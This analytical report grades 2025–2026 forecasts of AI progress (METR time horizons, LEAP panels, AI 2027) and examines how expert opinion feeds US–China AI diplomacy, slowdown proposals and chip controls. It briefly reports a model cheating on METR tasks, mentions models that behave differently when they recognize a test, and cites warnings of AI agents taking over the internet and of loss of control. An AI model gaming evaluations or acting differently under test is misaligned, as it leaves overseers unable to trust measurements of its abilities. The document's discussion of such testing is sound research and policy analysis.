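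The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons looks better so far. In May 2026, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours, and the public 3 hours.

That was still the highest 80% figure in METR's data file on October 6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but the file had no figures for newer models. METR couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate for Mythos is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The experts' 3.4 hours will probably turn out too low, since models have kept improving, but the October data can't confirm that.

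METR's November result of 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) doesn't settle the question either, because it is a 50% horizon measured on a new set of tasks. In the October file, a model's 50% horizon was roughly four to ten times as long as its 80% horizon, so comparing 27 hours with 3.4 hours would make the experts look far more wrong than they were.

Scoring a forecast early can be misleading. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast "much too conservative". METR's November result was 27 hours, close to the original 24. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but Cotra may have given up on a good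 forecast too soon.

METR's time horizon measurements show the speed of progress more reliably than its exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

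### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster said the question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the forecasters' accuracy would show whether it was.

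On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

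The Riemann proof clearly fits LEAP's wording. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof wouldn't satisfy a stricter question from Metaculus (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge hasn't written a conventional paper that a journal could publish. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The median answer to the Metaculus question, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035.

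LEAP's median forecasts for the same event score very differently depending on the deadline. The 60% chance by 2040 gets a good Brier score of 0.16, while the 20% chance by 2030 gets 0.64 and the 10% chance by 2027 gets 0.81. The typical expert was right that AI would probably do this by 2040, but seems to have expected it in the late 2030s.

The event happening doesn't refute the 20% forecast, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. If a forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated events, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of them will happen. A critic who then quoted only that forecast would make the forecaster seem wrong, even though all ten probabilities were right.

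The proof is still evidence about which forecasters to trust. The most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave it at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Someone who had equally trusted a forecaster who said 50% and one who said 20% should now favor the first by five to two, because the first considered the event two and a half times as likely. That is a meaningful shift, but the second forecaster could easily be right about other things.

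Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying. If a forecaster gave each of five unrelated events a 20% chance and all five happened, either the forecasts were badly wrong or a one-in-3,125 coincidence occurred. But the events in AI forecasts are rarely unrelated, so five surprises may have one cause. Better reinforcement learning, for example, could raise scores in both mathematics and programming.

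### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review is the broadest attempt to compare groups. Todd compared 2025 forecasts by LEAP's experts, superforecasters and the public, along with predictions by company leaders, with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

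The largest gap was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

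Todd has a stake in these results. In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics said it repeated company hype. A finding that most people expected slower progress than occurred makes that article look better. Todd is also on the LEAP panel and had made forecasts on some of the questions being scored. The review came out before the end of 2026, so it is subject to the bias against slow forecasts, though that bias can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

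To Todd's credit, the review includes some of Todd's own poor forecasts. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may turn out too high.

Todd offers two explanations for the slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. People also misjudge how scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test may look like almost no progress, but if scores keep doubling at a steady rate, the same amount of progress will later take AI from 10% to 20%.

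Superforecasters seem to have learned the lesson. By spring 2026, their median dates for AGI and for eight-hour tasks were earlier than the experts'.

### A full year of results

The AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey avoids the problem of early scoring because its questions closed at the end of the year. Participants came mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

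| What participants forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
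| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores very accurately and slightly overestimated how well AI would fix software. Their biggest errors were outside the benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned and far more public concern than there was. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

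People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, whose slight lead wasn't statistically significant. Because 90% of participants expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the later group expected it in the 2030s. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about skeptics who expect it in, say, 2070.

Believers and skeptics about near-term AGI may forecast benchmarks equally well. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, he differs from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mainly over how much benchmarks show about progress toward AGI. If the two predicted the same test scores, even a perfect record on benchmarks couldn't show which of them was right about AGI.

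### Predictions that came too early

Some prominent predictions of rapid AI progress have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and had settled five by early September. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site also counts three other predictions as misses: Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

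The success rate of one in five may be low because the site looks for the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Some misses are also worse than others. Amodei's prediction was wrong about code in general, but Claude had reportedly written 95% of the code for one of Anthropic's own projects by January 2026, which is the kind of delay Todd describes. Hinton's prediction was wrong about a whole profession, which involves much more than reading scans.

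The one correct forecast was about a mathematics contest, while the wrong ones were about jobs, everyday work or intelligence in general. Five cases are far too few to prove a pattern, but skeptics would expect believers to be more accurate about tests than about work.

### The changing dates of AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set their scenario in the year they considered most likely for AGI, but their median dates were later. These can differ because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any later year, and still think AGI will probably not arrive until 2029 or later.

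Later updates to the forecast used two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system that the company would rather use alone for AI research than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
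|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change in their forecast dates partly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. In August, they moved those dates only slightly earlier.

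After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a level their scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November. If METR's estimate is right, even people known for predicting very fast progress had predicted too little. The estimate is uncertain, and METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

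Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but frequent revisions make their accuracy harder to score. Admirers can quote the authors' forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026 if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, or the ones in between if it arrives in 2029. A fair score would weight each forecast by how long the authors held it, so they couldn't take credit for only the best one.

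Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up but that most of its predictions about politics and culture didn't. The distinction matters for the new forecast because it makes a political assumption, that neither governments nor companies will deliberately slow AI development by much.

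### Whether success in mathematics brings AGI closer

A skeptic can accept all these results and still expect AGI in 2050, because the most impressive ones come from work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. Lean could verify every line of the Riemann proof, but no program can give the same assurance that a scientist has chosen a promising research direction.

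METR's November tests give this argument some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

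Believers can answer that skeptics used to set different limits on what AI could do. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent success in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A program that checks proofs can reject bad ideas but doesn't supply good ones, so Claude's suggestion to Alpöge is evidence that AI can contribute ideas as well as calculations.

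The disagreement matters most for AI research, because automating it could lead to rapid progress in everything else. Much of that research is easy to check, since researchers can see whether a program runs or whether a new training method improves a model's scores. But the work also involves designing useful tests and deciding which experiments are worth the computing power. METR's result suggests that models were still poor at these judgments in November. But Mythos Preview had beaten human researchers more often than not in April's comparison of research decisions, so the evidence on judgment is mixed.

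AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment, but this doesn't favor either side, because Todd and most other forecasters expected none by now. AI revenue has grown much faster than almost everyone predicted, which shows that customers find AI useful but not that it can replace them.

Believers and skeptics could test part of their disagreement by forecasting how well AI will do work that a computer can't grade. For example, they could each predict how many of 100 AI-designed tests METR's researchers would consider useful at the end of 2027. If the number were still close to zero after another year of famous proofs by AI, it would be hard to argue that skill in mathematics had carried over to judgment. If it were 60, skeptics would need a different reason to expect AGI only around 2050.

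## How the reported balance of opinion affects policy

Expert views on AI reach governments mainly through dialogue participants, who brief officials, and through campaigners and politicians, who quote surveys and well-known scientists in public arguments. The agreements that participants credit to Track II dialogues would make sense whether AGI is three years away or fifty, and so would most of what the United States and China agreed about AI in 2026. The timing of AGI matters much more for chip controls and for proposals to slow AI development.

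### Agreements credited to Track II

China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, a former official, told NPR that before the talks resumed, American officials used Track II dialogues to try out ideas for them, including how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks at a summit in Woodside, California, in 2023.

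In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that this agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue".

Both accounts come from people with a stake in Track II's reputation. Beran is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several such dialogues. Her account is still easier to believe than Shanahan's, because she worked for the government that used the ideas and she claims less. She says officials found the dialogues useful, but she doesn't claim that the military talks would have stayed frozen without them. Shanahan says the nuclear agreement couldn't have happened without Track II, which outsiders could check only if they knew how each government reached its decision.

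In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, aisafetychina offers a rival explanation, that the nuclear agreement came out of the official AI talks the two governments held in Geneva in May 2024. But Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, judged that the talks made no meaningful progress, and Ryan Hass called them "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast. If they are right, Shanahan's explanation looks more plausible, though Hass takes part in a Track II dialogue himself. Years of private discussions probably made the nuclear agreement easier to reach, but no public evidence shows that those discussions were necessary.

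Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who has taken part in a Track II dialogue on economics, told NPR that such talks give each side a "road map" of the other's views and likely reactions, and can gain time and help prepare for official contacts. But he said they need some support from both governments to work, and can't make up for a lack of leadership or solve the biggest problems by themselves.

### The official AI dialogue of 2026

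The Geneva talks failed partly because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Hass concluded that diplomats should agree on an agenda before the next talks.

The next attempt began when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks.

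The two sides took about four months to prepare for the talks. During that time, some former American officials argued that the talks would be worthwhile even if they produced no agreement. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who said that talking lets Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities in AI. That may be true, but it would do little to reassure the Chinese experts who already suspect that Americans want safety cooperation to gather intelligence.

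The first session took place in New York on September 20, during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence about AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

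Xi made a state visit to Washington the same week. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, but the analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

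The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence", or SI, is just the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the name is no evidence that either government expects AGI soon.

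On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also set up the direct channel for serious incidents. But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

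Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and later to "major" operations. A rule covering any military decision would apply to a single drone choosing a target, but a rule covering major operations might not. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports Xi's more general view that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control".

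Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips also remained unresolved. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

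### How beliefs shape the agenda

American and Chinese officials can discuss the use of AI by criminals and terrorists without agreeing about AGI. Existing models can find software flaws that experts missed for decades, and a gang could use a Chinese model to attack an American bank or an American model to attack a Chinese one. R. David Edelman told Brookings that both countries clearly worry about non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

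Loss of control is harder to discuss, because it worries people most if they expect AI to become much more capable. Graylin and colleagues expected proposals about it to get little support in China. Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive probably explain only part of this, because a regulator whose job is to control information would concentrate on chatbots' answers even if AGI were two years away.

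Some Chinese experts do take loss of control seriously. aisafetychina summarizes several articles that appeared around Trump's visit to Beijing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks that the two countries should assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named it as a high-risk subject suitable for cooperation. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems.

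These articles don't necessarily contradict Graylin, who was describing laboratories and regulators. Scholars of international relations have more freedom to write about distant risks, and they were writing when Beijing wanted its dialogue with Washington to look promising. Xi's statements about human control show that the subject isn't taboo, but such statements need less detail than a proposal to test for loss of control, which has to specify which models to test, who tests them and what happens if a model fails.

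Technical exchanges may avoid the problem. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the Brookings event in October that the two sides compare ways of testing models that may behave differently when they recognize a test. An engineer who thinks AGI is far off still has reason to want this, because a model that behaves well only during tests is a problem at any level of ability.

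Singer also recommends starting with tests, especially how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it. He suggests that officials consult AI companies, which know the models best, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests. Each side would withhold some information, such as the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data.

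Other experts disagree about how much to ask for. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong model for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side would give the other limited information about worrying incidents, perhaps beginning with those already in the news.

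A session in Shanghai on AGI cooperation produced a similar idea, which Graylin considered the clearest practical proposal of his trip. China and the United States could keep their own laws but share categories for AI incidents, a form for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. Its supporters cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. Graylin thinks the precedent is relevant because those two countries expected to remain adversaries when they signed it.

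Distrust and disputes over chips may be bigger obstacles to cooperation than disagreement about AGI. People Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export control lists. Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. Even if the two governments agreed on when AGI will arrive, they might therefore still disagree about how to respond.

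### The call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a much more ambitious proposal, arguing in an essay that leading labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Within hours, Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026).

The essay's argument depends on a very short timeline. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

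Beijing responded mostly to the parts of the essay about China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Analysts the newspaper interviewed thought the companies wanted to protect their market position, since the companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. NPR also reported that the proposal had not been well received in China.

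The conflict that state newspapers noticed is in the essay itself, even though they have obvious reasons to criticize American companies. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the chips needed for advanced AI. Amodei could answer that a slowdown works only if nobody can race ahead while others wait, and that chip controls help ensure this. A Chinese official who thinks AGI is far off has little reason to accept that answer, because China would give up growth now to prevent a danger the official doesn't expect for decades. An official who expects AGI soon might not accept it either, because accepting it would leave China behind at the most important moment.

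Chinese officials did acknowledge risks from AI. That same weekend, the minister of state security published an essay listing six main ones, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Threats to the regime don't require AGI, so a government can be very worried about AI and still see no reason to slow down with its rival.

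Washington didn't support the slowdown either. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that would not happen. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins." Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because it would cost the United States its edge over China. Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they build but also thought it was important to stay ahead.

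None of these three politicians relied on a survey of experts in their reported remarks. Their main argument was that China wouldn't stop, which appeals to people whether or not they expect AGI soon. Those who do may want to reach it before China does, and those who expect only better office software may still want American companies to sell it.

### Experts in political arguments

When politicians cite experts, they often choose a few famous ones instead of reporting what the whole field thinks. In 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener promoted SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, by citing support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and cited the opposition of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Both politicians could truthfully say that a leading scientist agreed with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill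 that September. The disagreement was about whether the bill would make AI safer without imposing too great a burden, so neither citation shows how many researchers expected AGI soon.

The 2023 extinction statement, which António Guterres presented as experts' common view, can't show how many experts disagree, because people signed it only if they agreed.

Chinese writers use expert opinion in similar ways. The essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of scientists, to argue that AI was advancing rapidly and that managing its risks had become a global issue. Four months later, articles in Global Times quoted "Chinese experts" who saw the American slowdown debate as a way of containing China. Readers would conclude from the essay that Chinese specialists wanted to work with the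 United States on AI risk, but might conclude from the articles that they considered the American warnings a trick, and some specialists may hold both views.

Expert surveys can also mislead when readers don't notice what kind of expert answered. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts, not AI researchers, how AI would affect the balance of power by 2035. The summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), includes no date for AGI, so it isn't evidence of whether AI experts expect AGI soon.

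The survey is more useful for its findings on governments. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Respondents considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

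About 46% of respondents expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected this ability to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the split probably reflects disagreement about whether progress will keep depending on ever larger models, which only a few organizations can afford, or whether someone will find a cheaper method that many more can afford.

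The disagreement over how many groups will be able to build advanced AI may matter as much to policy as the date of AGI. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most advanced AI if a few companies in those countries control it. But if dozens of groups can build it, even a perfect agreement would leave out many of the people the two governments worry about.

Most participants in Track II dialogues on AI specialize in foreign policy and security, so the Council's respondents may resemble them more than any panel of AI researchers does. A government that hears from both the participants and the respondents might mistake the views of one profession for two independent readings of expert opinion.

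### When "most experts are skeptics" misleads

Suppose a minister's staff ask 100 AI experts when they expect AGI. Twenty-five expect it by 2039, and 75 expect it later, most of them decades later. An adviser correctly tells the minister that most experts are skeptics. The minister concludes that AGI is not urgent and cancels a program to prepare for it.

The minister needed to know how likely early AGI was, not just which group was larger. If each of the 25 gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2039 and each of the other 75 gives it 10%, the average is 25%. Suppose the program costs $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2039, but achieve nothing otherwise. At a 25% chance, its expected benefit is $5 billion, and it would be worth paying for at any chance above 10%.

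The minister could make the same mistake even if every expert were a skeptic. The typical LEAP expert is a skeptic but would keep the program in the example, because their forecast implies a chance of about 20% by 2039.

Canceling the program would make sense if it would prevent only $6 billion of damage, because its expected benefit at a 25% chance would then be $1.5 billion, less than its cost. A believer who reported only that "a quarter of experts expect AGI by 2039" could also mislead the minister, by making every expensive preparation sound urgent. The decision depends on how likely AGI is by then, how much damage it would do and how much the program would help, and none of these can be reliably worked out from a count of believers and skeptics.

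Anton Korinek, an economist who heads research on transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, similarly advised policymakers at a Washington event in October to "prepare for a range, not for a point forecast". He was discussing AI's economic effects, but the same applies to AGI. A government that plans only for AGI in 2050 will be unprepared if it arrives in 2032, and one that plans only for 2028 may spend heavily on programs it doesn't need for decades.

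### Which policies depend on the date

Some policies make sense on almost any forecast, while others could be wise or wasteful depending on when AGI arrives.

| Policy | If AGI is decades away | If AGI is a few years away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and emergency contacts | Help with cyberattacks and malfunctions that current AI could cause | Help with larger incidents that leave less time to react |
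| Exchanging methods for testing models | Helps to find dangerous abilities in current models | Becomes more urgent as models improve |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Makes an accidental war less likely | Makes an accidental war less likely |
| Controls on chip exports | May push China to build its own industry long before AGI arrives | Could preserve an American lead when it matters most |
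| Slowing the most advanced AI | Delays benefits, perhaps for little extra safety | Gives researchers time to make AI safer |

An emergency contact is useful because neither government may know at first whether an AI system has malfunctioned or someone has ordered an attack. Xiao Qian has warned that one country could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent started probing American power stations by mistake, a phone call might prevent retaliation. The call would help only if someone answered and believed the caller, so the two governments would need to test the channel and agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, both of which take fairly few resources.

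The Council on Foreign Relations survey gives another reason to do this early. If a serious accident is the most likely trigger for new rules, politicians may write those rules within weeks of a disaster, when they are frightened and have few facts. Reports of smaller incidents would give them better evidence.

The case for chip controls depends much more on timing. Graylin and colleagues cite projections in Congress that China will be able to make chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Supporters can argue that the controls delay China. That delay would be extremely valuable if AGI arrived in 2028, but much less valuable if it arrived in 2050, when China would have had more than two decades to catch up. Critics reply that China's workarounds may become permanent, while a future American government could drop the controls. Graylin judges that the controls are "working narrowly while losing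 ground more broadly".

But people can also support chip controls for other reasons. Bessent defended America's technological lead as protection against Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, which is a reason to want the controls even if AGI never arrives. A legislator who learned that AGI was forty years away might find one argument for the controls weaker and still vote for them.

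### The cost of preparing too early

Preparing for early AGI has drawbacks even when the government spends little on it. Slowing AI development could delay medical treatments and useful products. Rules written for today's language models might not fit whatever replaces them. Officials who work on AGI have less time to deal with fraud, job losses or faulty software. If they warn the public that AGI will arrive by 2029 and it doesn't, people may ignore a better warning later.

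Preparation can also give governments a reason to treat too much as a security matter. Cai warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. Some preparations may also reduce safety. Several people Graylin met argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing their models. These people have a commercial interest in ending the restrictions, but a laboratory with few chips must choose between using them to test a model and using them to improve it.

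These are good reasons not to treat every policy that might help with AGI as urgent. They are weaker objections to an emergency phone line or a common form for reporting incidents, because both would be useful even if AI improved only slightly. For more expensive policies, a government could prepare plans now and decide what evidence would trigger them, such as an outside assessment that AI was doing most of the research at a leading lab.

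Waiting for evidence is risky too. The Biden administration took about a year to reach an agreement to reopen a frozen military channel, and four months passed between Trump and Xi's announcement of an AI dialogue and its first session. If AI began improving as fast as some forecasters now expect, governments that waited for proof might have only months to negotiate, using negotiators who had never worked together.
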